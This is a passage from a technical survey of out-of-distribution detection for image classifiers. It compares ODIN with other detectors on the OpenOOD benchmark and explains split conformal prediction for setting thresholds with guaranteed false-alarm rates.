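DeConf-C had the lowest FPR95 in every row without using any OOD data, so the repair succeeded on these benchmarks. Most of the gain came from the new classifier rather than the new rule for $\varepsilon$, since the two right-hand columns both use that rule. DeConf-C requires retraining, so unlike a post-hoc detector, it can't be added to a classifier already in use. Its accuracy on familiar images was slightly lower, at 75.9% instead of 77.0% for CIFAR-100 and 95.0% instead of 95.2% for CIFAR-10.

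New classes remained difficult to detect. Hsu and colleagues trained a network on photographs of 173 classes from DomainNet, which shows the same 345 classes in several styles. For photographs of the other 172 classes, AUROC was 75.1% with MSP, 69.9% with ODIN and 69.8% with DeConf-C. For quick line drawings of the 173 known classes, it was 78.8%, 96.4% and 96.9% respectively. ODIN and DeConf-C were therefore better than MSP at detecting a change of style but worse at detecting a change of class. In a system meant to recognise drawings of known objects, much of the improvement on drawings would appear as false alarms.

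### The perturbation on ImageNet

Huang and colleagues applied ODIN to classifiers trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with images of 480 by 480 pixels in the main experiment. The perturbation brought no further improvement on these larger images, so they set $\varepsilon$ to 0 and used only the temperature of 1,000. Without the perturbation, ODIN ranks images by mean gap.

Temperature scaling alone still improved on MSP. Huang and colleagues averaged FPR95 over four OOD sets showing plants and animals, scenes, places and textures. The average fell from 77.0% to 73.0% on a 101-layer ResNet and from 64.5% to 53.2% on a 121-layer DenseNet.

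Huang and colleagues found another way to use gradients on ImageNet with GradNorm, which uses the size of a gradient directly as the score. It takes the gradient of the difference between the predicted probabilities and a uniform distribution, with respect to the weights of the network's last layer instead of the pixels. On the ResNet, GradNorm's average FPR95 was 54.7%, compared with 73.0% for ODIN. GradNorm worked best at $T=1$, and its FPR95 rose to 70.9% at $T=1024$. A high temperature helps when the score is the top softmax probability, because it turns that score into a mean gap, but it doesn't help every detector that uses the softmax.

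## ODIN against seventeen other detectors on the OpenOOD benchmark

OpenOOD is a public benchmark that provides datasets, trained classifiers and software for comparing detectors under the same conditions. Zhang and colleagues built version 1.5 after reviewing more than 100 recent papers and finding that they did not choose datasets consistently. ODIN does much worse on OpenOOD than in its original tests. On near OOD images it does worse than MSP, the score that Liang and colleagues designed it to improve.

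### Shared classifiers and separate tuning data

All post-hoc detectors in OpenOOD work on the same trained networks, so differences in their results can't come from the classifiers. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 (200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes), Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, three times per dataset and averaged the results. For the full ImageNet, they used a ready-made 50-layer network, ResNet-50. The detectors also share a fixed group of OOD sets for each dataset.

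| Familiar data | Near OOD sets | Far OOD sets | OOD images for choosing settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | Handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), textures, scenes | 20 other classes of Tiny ImageNet |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | The same four | The same |
| ImageNet-200, ImageNet | SSB-hard, NINCO | Plants and animals (iNaturalist), textures, varied photographs (OpenImage-O) | Other images from OpenImage-O |

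SSB-hard contains 49,000 images from 980 classes of the larger ImageNet-21K, and NINCO contains 5,879 images selected by hand. Every near group includes a set from the same source as the familiar data. For example, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from the older Tiny Images collection, so they differ mainly in their classes.

Many detectors have settings, such as ODIN's temperature $T$ and perturbation size $\varepsilon$. The software tries a list of values on held-out familiar images and on the OOD images in the last column, whose classes don't appear in the test sets. It then runs the final test with the values that gave the highest AUROC. Liang and colleagues, by contrast, tuned ODIN separately on images from each OOD set in the test, a practice that Zhang and colleagues criticise for giving overoptimistic results.

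### ODIN and its baseline

Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, ran ODIN and seventeen other post-hoc detectors on three of the OpenOOD benchmarks. They were studying how much AUROC varies when the number of test images is limited, but their uncorrected figures can also be used to compare the detectors. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

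| Test | MSP | ODIN | ODIN's rank among the 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 87.7 | 80.3 | 11 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 80.4 | 79.8 | 7 |
| ImageNet-200, near | 83.3 | 80.3 | 12 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 91.0 | 87.2 | 10 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 77.6 | 79.4 | 8 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 90.2 | 91.9 | 4 |

ODIN scores lower than MSP on all three near tests and higher on two of the three far ones. Zhang and colleagues' averages over three training runs show the same pattern. So do the results on the full ImageNet, where ODIN scores 74.8% against MSP's 76.0% on near images and 89.5% against 85.2% on far ones.

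The size of ODIN's loss to MSP on CIFAR-10 is less certain. Averaged over three runs, ODIN scores 82.9% on near images and MSP 88.0%, a gap of about 5 points instead of 7. ODIN's result varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.85 points compared with 0.25 for MSP. On CIFAR-100, the gap on near images is only about half a point.

Generalized ODIN, the retrained version by Hsu and colleagues, does better on the far CIFAR tests, with an AUROC of 95.5% for CIFAR-10 and 85.7% for CIFAR-100. On near images, it slightly beats MSP for CIFAR-10, at 89.1%, but is 6 points below MSP for ImageNet-200, at 77.3%, and about 5 points below for the full ImageNet, at 70.8%. Retraining also lowered the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.3% to 74.5%.

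### Energy, Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and ViM

Four of the rivals use information that MSP ignores. The energy score is the logarithm of the softmax denominator:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

The energy score depends on the overall level of the logits, which the softmax cancels out. A cat image with logits 6, 2 and 1 and an aeroplane image with logits −1, −5 and −6 both have an MSP of 97.6%, but their energy scores are 6.02 and −0.98. A high score means the input is familiar.

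The Mahalanobis score uses the features $f(x)$ that the network computes just before the logits. With $\mu_k$ as the average features of class $k$ and $\Sigma$ as the covariance matrix of the features around their class averages, the score is

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_k \, (f(x)-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_k)$$

The matrix gives less weight to deviations in directions where the features normally vary a lot. A deviation of 10 adds 1 to the squared distance along a direction with a standard deviation of 10, but 100 along a direction with a standard deviation of 1.

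The nearest-neighbour score (KNN) is the distance from an image's features to those of its $k$-th nearest training image, so a high score means the image is unfamiliar. Unlike the Mahalanobis score, it doesn't assume that each class forms a single rounded cloud. However, the system must store the features of many training images. Zhang and colleagues warn that this takes up memory and exposes the training data to privacy attacks.

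ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, finds the directions in which the features of training images vary most and measures how much of a new image's features lies outside them. It rescales this remainder and uses it as the logit of an extra "none of the above" class. The softmax probability of that class is the OOD score, so a high score again means the image is unfamiliar.

Novello and colleagues obtained these AUROCs, in per cent, with the near result first and the far result second:

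| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 87.7 / 91.0 | 80.4 / 77.6 | 83.3 / 90.2 |
| ODIN | 80.3 / 87.2 | 79.8 / 79.4 | 80.3 / 91.9 |
| Energy | 86.9 / 91.7 | 80.8 / 79.7 | 82.6 / 91.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 86.7 / 90.2 | 58.8 / 70.1 | 62.5 / 74.9 |
| KNN | 90.7 / 93.1 | 80.3 / 82.3 | 81.8 / 93.5 |
| ViM | 88.5 / 93.1 | 74.8 / 82.1 | 78.8 / 91.5 |

On near images, KNN and ViM are the best of these six detectors for CIFAR-10, but MSP is the best for ImageNet-200. For CIFAR-100, ViM is 4.5 points better than MSP on far images and 5.6 points worse on near ones. Five of the eighteen detectors come first in at least one of the six tests.

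The Mahalanobis score's AUROC on near images falls from 86.7% to 58.8% when the familiar data change from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100. The relative Mahalanobis score removes most of this problem with a small correction. It subtracts the image's distance to the training data as a whole, ignoring the classes, and so measures how much closer the image is to one class than to the training data in general. In the three-run averages of Zhang and colleagues, this correction raised the near AUROC for CIFAR-100 from 58.7% to 80.2%.

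A detector that does well on one dataset can do poorly on another. ASH, which removes most of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest, ranks first on far images for ImageNet-200, at 94.2%. On near images for CIFAR-10 it reaches only 74.1%, 13.6 points below MSP. GradNorm, the gradient score that Huang and colleagues used to beat ODIN on ImageNet, reaches 53.8% on the same CIFAR-10 test, close to guessing.

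Later work has found the same instability. In *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Rakotoarivony (2025) compared sixteen existing detectors, excluding ODIN, on several networks and datasets. At least nine methods reached the top three for at least one combination of network and dataset. He describes scores based on the classifier's output as better near the class boundaries and overconfident far away, and distance scores as the reverse. The OpenOOD results for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 mostly fit this account, but KNN's first place on the near images for CIFAR-10 doesn't.

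His remedy is to multiply several scores together, which relies on different scores agreeing more often about familiar images than about unfamiliar ones. To check this, he compared the class with the highest logit to the class whose average features were nearest to the image's. On one network, the two matched for 74% of ImageNet images but only 32% to 52% of the images in four OOD sets. The combined detector lowered the average FPR95 on those four sets to 27.6%, 6 points below the best single method.

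### Possible reasons for ODIN's fall

ODIN can now lose to MSP because the tuning has changed. The settings that Liang and colleagues tried included $T=1$ and $\varepsilon=0$, which make ODIN identical to MSP, so their procedure could choose MSP when no other setting did better. It nearly did so on the held-out classes of CIFAR-100, where it chose a perturbation of at most 0.0002.

OpenOOD probably doesn't let ODIN set the perturbation to zero. *One Model, Many Behaviors*, a large study of how training affects OOD detection by Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), follows the OpenOOD protocol and lists ODIN's settings as temperatures of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and perturbations of 0.0014 and 0.0028. Without a zero setting, ODIN has to change every image by at least seven times the amount that worked best on new classes in the original paper. If the published OpenOOD figures come from the same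 list, the missing zero accounts for some of ODIN's loss on near images.

Two other detectors in the comparison also suggest, though indirectly, that ODIN's perturbation is more likely than its temperature to have hurt its results on the near tests. TempScale is MSP at a temperature fitted for calibration, with no perturbation. Novello and colleagues measured 87.7%, 81.0% and 83.7% for it on the near tests, better than ODIN each time and the best of all eighteen detectors for ImageNet-200, so a moderate temperature does no harm. MLS uses the highest logit as its score. At a high temperature and without the perturbation, ODIN ranks images by the mean gap between the highest logit and the others. MLS should give nearly the same order if the average of the other logits changes little from image to image. It reached 86.9% on near images for CIFAR-10, 6.6 points more than ODIN.

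The choice of tuning images may also affect ODIN's results. For ImageNet-200 they come from OpenImage-O, a far set, which could explain why ODIN ranks fourth on far images and twelfth on near ones. This explanation fails for CIFAR-10, where the tuning images come from Tiny ImageNet, one of the near sets, and ODIN still has its largest loss on near images.

Another possible reason is that some of the original test images were too easy. Zhang and colleagues left out the shrunken versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet that Liang and colleagues had used, because obvious resizing artefacts make detection trivial, a finding they credit to Tack and colleagues (2020). Shrinking a photograph carelessly can leave jagged edges and other fine patterns, and a detector may respond to those instead of to the unfamiliar object.

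However, resizing artefacts can't explain all of ODIN's early success. ODIN also did much better than MSP on the cropped patches, which Liang and colleagues had not shrunk, although these patches also look unlike CIFAR images.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN on several datasets with the same network, using the DenseNet weights that Liang and colleagues had published for CIFAR-10. They measured an AUROC of 99.1% on Tiny ImageNet, 97.9% on LSUN and 89.9% on SVHN. A change of classifier can't explain the lower result on SVHN, which is one of OpenOOD's far sets and was absent from the original tests. Tuning also matters. Hsu and colleagues reported that ODIN missed 13.8% of SVHN images with settings chosen for SVHN, compared with 51% at the fixed threshold of Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, although the two figures come from different DenseNets.

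Other detectors are also sensitive to appearance. In what Zhang and colleagues call full-spectrum detection, the familiar test images also include corrupted photographs, drawings and other unusual pictures of known classes, which a detector should accept. On the near test for ImageNet, most detectors lost more than 10 points of AUROC, and MSP fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. ODIN's advantage on far images may therefore be less useful in a system whose familiar inputs vary in style.

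### The effect of the training recipe

The same detector can also perform very differently on two networks with the same design and training images. Researchers often train classifiers on altered copies of the images to improve accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that AugMix, which blends several distorted versions of a photograph, raised the AUROC of MSP on near images for ImageNet by 1.5 points and that of ASH by 4.0 points, to 82.2%, the highest in their study. Another technique, RegMixup, improved MSP's performance on ImageNet-200 but worsened ASH's.

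Krumpl and colleagues studied this on a larger scale, running 21 post-hoc detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. The training methods included ordinary training, training against adversarial attacks, various image alterations, self-supervised learning and recent recipes for high accuracy. The researchers used eight OOD sets in four groups: near, far, extreme (handwritten digits and small pictures of clothes) and synthetic (images that imitate faults such as a broken sensor). They chose each detector's settings again for every network, so the results don't merely reflect settings that suited another network.

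In this study, the average AUROC rose with classifier accuracy up to about 76%, the level of ordinary training, and then tended to fall, although many researchers had assumed that more accurate classifiers are also better at detecting OOD images. Above that level the correlation was very weak, and the training recipe mattered more than the accuracy. A network with ordinary training had an average AUROC of 88.9% over all detectors and OOD sets. One trained with AugMix was more accurate and averaged 89.7%. TorchVision 2, a recipe that combines several recent techniques, gave the highest accuracy, 80.9%, but an average AUROC of only 74.3%.

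TorchVision 2 includes MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. The table gives FPR95 for two detectors with iNaturalist as the OOD set. ReAct caps unusually high activations before the network computes the logits.

| Training | Accuracy on ImageNet | FPR95, highest logit | FPR95, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2% | 30.6% | 16.8% |
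| MixUp | 77.6% | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 77.5% | 88.6% |

ReAct works on ordinary networks because unfamiliar images tend to produce more irregular activations than familiar ones, so capping the highest activations affects unfamiliar images more. Measurements by Krumpl and colleagues suggest that it stops working because this difference faded with each step down the table, as the features became smaller and closer together and the highest logits of different images became more alike. Detectors based on distances or on more general statistics of the features were less affected.

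The researchers then divided the variation in AUROC among its possible sources. The OOD group accounted for 34%, the particular combination of network and detector for 21%, the network alone for 10%, and the detector alone for only 7%. When they left out the near OOD group, on which most detectors do poorly, the combination's share rose to about a third. Even SCALE, a relative of ASH and the most reliable detector overall, had an average rank of 5.15 out of 21.

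The change of network is a plausible cause of ODIN's poor results on OpenOOD. Zhang and colleagues replaced the DenseNet with a ResNet-18, and the combination of network and detector accounts for a large share of the variation in results. In the original ODIN paper, the gains were already smaller on the Wide ResNet than on the DenseNet. Training recipes such as MixUp can't explain the poor results, because the post-hoc comparison used ordinary training. Running ODIN on the DenseNet and the ResNet-18 with the same settings and OOD sets would directly test the effect of the network.

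Differences in software can also change a ranking. GRAM, which examines correlations between features in several layers, reached only 52.6% on near images for CIFAR-10 in the results of Novello and colleagues. It was among the best detectors in the 2026 study by Krumpl and colleagues, with an average rank of 6.54. Krumpl and colleagues chose a different version of the OpenOOD code, in which GRAM follows its inventors' implementation more closely. The two studies also used different datasets, so the code is only one possible reason for the change.

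### One threshold for several OOD sets

OpenOOD ranks detectors mainly by AUROC, which doesn't show whether one threshold will work for different kinds of unfamiliar images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues examined this with ODIN and SNGP, the network with a different kind of output layer, using CIFAR-10 as the familiar data for both. The equal-error rate in the table is the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally frequent, with the threshold set separately for each OOD set.

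| | Tiny ImageNet | LSUN | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, ODIN | 99.1% | 97.9% | 89.9% |
| AUROC, SNGP | 97.4% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Equal-error rate, ODIN | 4.7% | 4.4% | 18.5% |
| Equal-error rate, SNGP | 8.4% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The false-alarm rate depends only on the familiar images, so a detector whose equal-error rate differs between two datasets needs a different threshold for each. ODIN's errors balance on LSUN at a threshold that flags 4.4% of CIFAR-10 images, but on SVHN at a much stricter one that flags 18.5%. For SNGP, almost the same threshold balances the errors on both datasets. The AUROCs on LSUN don't reveal this difference between the detectors, since they are only 1.2 points apart, though the 9-point gap on SVHN does show that ODIN has a problem there.

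A deployed detector needs a single threshold, so Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also set one for each detector by balancing its errors on CIFAR-100, which stood in for unknown images. ODIN then missed 0.5% of Tiny ImageNet, 1.9% of LSUN and 17.0% of SVHN, and flagged 19.6% of familiar images. SNGP missed 3.2%, 0.9% and 0.8% of the same three datasets, and flagged 16.2% of familiar images. Switching to this threshold from the one that accepts 95% of familiar images cut ODIN's misses on SVHN from 51% to 17% but almost quadrupled its false alarms.

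They also proposed a measure that takes the threshold into account, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). It is the average of the areas under two curves, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate, each plotted against the threshold. A low value means that many thresholds work well. On SVHN, AUTC was 40.4% for ODIN and 18.3% for SNGP.

AUTC requires scores between 0 and 1, and rescaling the scores changes it even if their order stays the same. With ten classes and a temperature of 1,000, ODIN's raw scores all lie close to 0.1, so its AUTC depends on how the evaluator rescales them. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge AUTC's sensitivity to rescaling and recommend also reporting error rates at a fixed threshold, which developers should choose without using the OOD sets in the final test.

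## Split conformal prediction: a threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate

Split conformal prediction sets a detector's threshold from familiar data alone. It works with any OOD score and keeps the average false-alarm rate at or below a level the developer chooses in advance. It splits the familiar data into one part for training and another for calibration. In this section, a high score means that an input is unfamiliar, so MSP and ODIN scores need a minus sign.

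### The procedure

For a score $s$ and a false-alarm level $\alpha$, such as 0.05, the method has four steps:

1. Set aside $n$ familiar inputs as a calibration set. They must play no part in training the classifier or choosing the detector's settings.
2. Compute the scores of the calibration inputs, $s(x_1), \dots, s(x_n)$.
3. For a new input $x$, compute $s(x)$ and count the calibration scores that are at least as high. The conformal p-value is one more than this count, divided by $n+1$.
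4. Flag the input as OOD if the p-value is at most $\alpha$.

In symbols, with vertical bars for the number of items in a set, the p-value is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + |\{i : s(x_i) \ge s(x)\}|}{n+1}$$

The p-value is roughly the share of familiar inputs that score at least as high as the new one. Suppose the calibration set has 99 inputs and two of them score at least as high as the new input. The p-value is then (1 + 2)/100, or 0.03. A detector with $\alpha = 0.05$ flags the input, while one with $\alpha = 0.01$ accepts it.

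The rule amounts to a threshold on the score. With 99 calibration inputs and $\alpha = 0.05$, the detector flags a new input if at most four calibration scores are at least as high, which means its score must exceed the fifth-highest calibration score. The extra 1 in the numerator counts the new input itself, so the p-value is never below $1/(n+1)$. A detector therefore needs at least 19 calibration inputs to flag anything at $\alpha = 0.05$, and at least 999 at $\alpha = 0.001$.

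The direction of the inequality in the formula depends on whether high or low scores mean unfamiliar. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use scores on which low means unfamiliar, so they count the calibration scores at or below the new one. Novello and colleagues use scores on which high means unfamiliar, but their equation for the p-value still counts the lower scores. Taken literally, it would give the input in the example a p-value of (1 + 97)/100, or 0.98, and the detector would accept it. This is almost certainly a notation error, because the definitions just before and after the equation count the higher scores.

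### Why the guarantee holds

The guarantee requires only exchangeability, which means that if the new input is familiar, every ordering of the calibration inputs and the new input is equally likely. Independent draws from the same distribution meet this condition. Kaur, Jha and colleagues give a short rank-based proof of the guarantee in *iDECODe*, which presents a conformal detector for images and sounds.

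Suppose the new input is familiar and no two scores are equal. There are then $n+1$ familiar scores, and the new one is equally likely to take any place in their ranking. Its p-value is its place, counted from the top, divided by $n+1$. The p-value is therefore equally likely to be any of $1/(n+1), 2/(n+1), \dots, 1$, and the probability of a false alarm is

$$P(p(x) \le \alpha) = \frac{\lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

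The brackets mean rounding down. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the probability is 5/100, or exactly 5%, for 99 calibration inputs and 5/101, or about 4.95%, for 100. Ties can only increase the count of scores that are at least as high, so they make false alarms rarer.

The proof uses no property of the classifier or the score, and it holds for any size of calibration set. It does require that the calibration inputs are as new to the detector as later inputs. If a nearest-neighbour detector is calibrated on images that are also among its stored training images, each calibration image has a distance of zero to itself. The threshold is then zero, and the detector flags almost every new image.

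### Misses, subgroups and drift

The guarantee covers false alarms but not misses. Even a random score satisfies it. At $\alpha = 0.05$, a detector using such a score flags 5% of familiar inputs and misses 95% of unfamiliar ones. How many OOD inputs a conformal detector catches at a given $\alpha$ depends on the score.

The false-alarm rate is also an average over all familiar inputs, and it can be much higher for some kinds of input. If 90% of familiar inputs are daytime photographs with a false-alarm rate of 2%, and 10% are night photographs with a rate of 32%, the overall rate is still 5%. When the system can tell which group an input belongs to, a separate calibration set for each group bounds the rate within that group.

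Drift is a more serious problem. If familiar inputs change after calibration, for example because of a new camera, they are no longer exchangeable with the calibration inputs and the proof no longer applies. Suppose familiar scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold gives 5% false alarms. A drift that raises these scores by half a standard deviation increases the rate to about 13%, and a full standard deviation increases it to about 26%. The calibration set doesn't reflect this change, so the developer has to look for it in new data.

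If the developer knows how the distribution has changed, weights can correct the p-value. Lee, Popov and Ren (2026), in *Full conformal novelty detection*, describe a version in which each input has a weight $w$, the ratio of its new probability density to its old one:

$$p(x) = \frac{w(x) + \sum_{i:\, s(x_i) \ge s(x)} w(x_i)}{w(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)}$$

Suppose night photographs made up 10 of 100 calibration images but now make up 40% of familiar inputs. Each night image gets a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4, and each daytime image gets a weight of 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. If three night images and no daytime images score higher than a new night image, its ordinary p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04, and the detector flags it at $\alpha = 0.05$. The weighted p-value is (4 + 12)/(4 + 100), or about 0.15, so the detector accepts it. The correction only works for a shift that the developer can measure,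 so it doesn't cover an unexpected camera fault.

### A threshold for ODIN

Split conformal prediction can set the threshold for ODIN's score, so the two methods can be used together. A developer fixes ODIN's temperature and perturbation size, computes ODIN scores on the calibration set, and flags new images according to their p-values.

The conformal step hardly changes the AUROC. A higher score never gets a higher p-value, so the ranking stays the same apart from ties. Kaur and colleagues compared the AUROC of a score with that of its conformal p-values, using CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. On SVHN, both AUROCs were 92.86%. On the other four OOD sets, they differed by at most 0.01 percentage points. Ties arise because $n$ calibration inputs allow only $n+1$ different p-values. All inputs that score above the whole calibration set get the same p-value, so a system that ranks its flags for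 human review should keep the original scores.

P-values put different scores on a common scale. ODIN's scores at a high temperature differ only slightly from one input to another, whereas Mahalanobis distances can run into the hundreds. For both, a p-value of 0.03 means that about 3% of familiar inputs score at least as high.

The miss rate of a conformal detector with $\alpha = 0.05$ is roughly the FPR95 of its score, since both use a threshold that accepts about 95% of familiar inputs. Benchmarks usually set this threshold on the familiar test images, while the conformal method uses separate familiar images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, a conformal threshold would guarantee ODIN's false-alarm rate, but ODIN would still miss about half of the house numbers in SVHN, as it did in the test by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues.

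### Sets of labels

Most research on conformal prediction aims to produce sets of labels instead of OOD flags. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) describes the standard method. This method scores pairs of an input and a possible label, and computes a cut-off $\hat{q}$ from correctly labelled calibration examples. For a new input, the prediction is the set of all labels whose score is at most $\hat{q}$. This set contains the true label with probability at least $1-\alpha$ if the new example is exchangeable with the calibration examples.

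A common score is one minus the classifier's probability for the label. With 99 calibration images and $\alpha = 0.05$, the cut-off is the 95th-lowest score for the correct labels. If that is 0.7, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 30%. A blurry picture with probabilities of 50% for "cat", 45% for "dog" and 5% for "horse" gets the set {cat, dog}. But if the classifier gives a picture of an aeroplane a 97.6% probability of "cat", the set is {cat}. A small set therefore doesn't show that an input is familiar, and no set can contain the right label if it isn't one of the classifier's labels.

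Zou and Liu (2024), in *Coverage-Guaranteed Prediction Sets for Out-of-Distribution Data*, show that this method, which they abbreviate as SCP, is equally vulnerable to drift. In their simulation with numerical predictions, only the amount of random noise in the outcome differed between calibration and testing. In 1,000 runs at each of six levels of $\alpha$, from 0.05 to 0.3, the prediction sets contained the true value less often than they should have.

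Conformal prediction can also use OOD scores to build sets of labels. Novello and colleagues adapted several of these scores to rate each class separately, then used 2,000 calibration images to build sets for CIFAR-10. At $\alpha = 0.005$, the sets contained an average of 1.85 of the ten labels with the Mahalanobis score, 2.44 with ordinary softmax probabilities and 7.15 with ODIN. At $\alpha = 0.05$, all three averages were below 1.2. The guarantee is the same for every score, but sets built from an uninformative score must include many labels to meet it.

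### How the false-alarm rate depends on the calibration set

The guaranteed 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. With the one set the developer has, the rate can be above or below 5%.

The distribution of this rate follows from another argument about ranks. Replace each calibration score by the share of all familiar inputs that score higher. If the scores are continuous, these shares are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. With $n = 1000$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is the 50th-highest calibration score, so the false-alarm rate is the 50th-smallest of 1,000 such numbers. This follows a Beta(50, 951) distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. In general it is

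$$\text{Beta}(\ell,\; n+1-\ell), \qquad \ell = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$$

With 1,000 calibration inputs, the false-alarm rate has a mean of 5.0% and a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points across calibration sets. About 95% of calibration sets give a rate between 3.7% and 6.4%. The next table gives the standard deviation, in percentage points, for other calibration set sizes.

| Calibration inputs | $\alpha$ = 5% | $\alpha$ = 1% |
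|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The spread is much larger relative to the target when $\alpha$ is small. With 100 calibration inputs and $\alpha$ = 1%, the standard deviation is about as large as the rate itself. Bates and colleagues note that even with 1,600 inputs, the actual rate can easily be above 1.5% when the nominal rate is 1%.

Novello and colleagues checked the formula on the more than 530,000 additional house-number photos that come with SVHN. They divided these into 53 calibration sets of 10,000, set $\alpha$ to 0.1, and measured the false-alarm rate for each set on the more than 520,000 images outside it. The 53 rates varied around 10%, and a Beta distribution fitted to them was very close to the predicted one, which has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The experiment confirms the formula when all the images come from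 one collection, but it wasn't designed to test what happens when familiar images change.

A developer who wants the false-alarm limit to hold for most calibration sets, not just on average, can raise the threshold. With 1,000 calibration inputs, moving it from the 50th-highest to the 41st-highest score keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% for more than 90% of calibration sets, but the detector then misses more out-of-distribution inputs.

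This adjustment works for one threshold chosen in advance. Bates and colleagues developed a correction that covers all thresholds at once. They choose bounds $b_1 \le b_2 \le \dots \le b_n$ such that all $n$ sorted random numbers between 0 and 1 lie below their respective bounds with probability at least $1-\delta$. They replace a p-value of $i/(n+1)$ with $b_i$. The corrected p-values are valid at every level for at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of calibration sets, a property called calibration-conditional validity.

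Many sequences of bounds satisfy this condition, and the choice affects how many inputs the detector can flag. A classical inequality adds the same amount to every p-value, about 0.039 for $n = 1000$ and $\delta = 0.1$, so a detector using it can never flag an input at a level of 3%. Bates and colleagues prefer bounds that are tight for small p-values. One of their corrections raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.0377, and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to only 0.0046.

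### Conformal AUROC

The same uncertainty affects benchmark results, because an AUROC depends on false-alarm rates estimated from a limited number of familiar test images. Novello and colleagues proposed a conformal AUROC, with safety certification in mind. They apply the correction of Bates and colleagues to every false-alarm rate on the curve and recompute the area. The corrected rates are higher, so the area is smaller. With $\delta = 0.01$, the corrected curve has at most a 1% chance of understating even one false-alarm rate.

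For the eighteen detectors they ran on OpenOOD, the corrected AUROC was usually 1 to 2 points lower. On near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, it fell by 1.2 points to 79.0% for ODIN, by 1.1 points to 86.6% for MSP and by 1.0 point to 89.7% for the nearest-neighbour score. The reduction was similar for all detectors, and the correction did not change which one came first in any of the six tests. On ADBench, an anomaly detection benchmark with generally much smaller datasets, the corrections were larger and more variable.

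The correction is therefore useful for reporting a cautious figure but does little to show which detector is best. It also accounts only for uncertainty from the sample of familiar test images, not from the choice of OOD images or from differences between training runs, which were considerable for ODIN.

### Testing many inputs at once

When OOD inputs are rare, most flags can be false alarms even at a false-alarm rate of 5%. If people must review every flag, a more relevant measure is the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of flagged inputs that are familiar.

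The Benjamini–Hochberg rule, a standard statistical method, controls this rate for a batch of $m$ inputs. It sorts the p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$, and flags the inputs with the $k$ lowest p-values. The next table shows an invented batch of ten inputs, with 999 calibration inputs and a target FDR of 10%.

| $k$ | p-value | Limit, $0.01k$ | Within the limit |
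|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.02 | yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.03 | yes |
| 4 | 0.043 | 0.04 | no |
| 5 | 0.049 | 0.05 | yes |
| 6 | 0.080 | 0.06 | no |
| 7 | 0.310 | 0.07 | no |
| 8 | 0.520 | 0.08 | no |
| 9 | 0.740 | 0.09 | no |
| 10 | 0.930 | 0.10 | no |

The largest $k$ whose p-value is within its limit is 5, so the rule flags the first five inputs, even though the fourth is over its own limit. If all ten inputs were familiar, an average of 0.5 of them would have a p-value of 0.05 or less, which is 10% of the five flagged. Flagging every input with a p-value of at most 0.1 would add the sixth but would not control the FDR.

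The rule becomes stricter when OOD inputs are rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 inputs, 100 of them OOD, the detector caught 80 and raised 495 false alarms. To reach an FDR of 10% with the same 80 catches, it could raise only about nine false alarms, a rate of 0.09%. The smallest possible p-value must be below that level, so the calibration set needs more than 1,100 inputs. The score must also separate the two groups well enough to catch 80 OOD inputs at that threshold.

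Benjamini and Hochberg designed their rule for independent p-values, but conformal p-values from one calibration set are not independent. If the calibration scores happen to be low, all the p-values in the batch tend to be too small. Bates and colleagues proved that the rule still keeps the FDR at or below $\alpha$ times the share of familiar inputs in the batch. Their proof shows that the dependence between the p-values of familiar inputs and the others is positive, and earlier work had shown that the rule controls the FDR under this kind of dependence.

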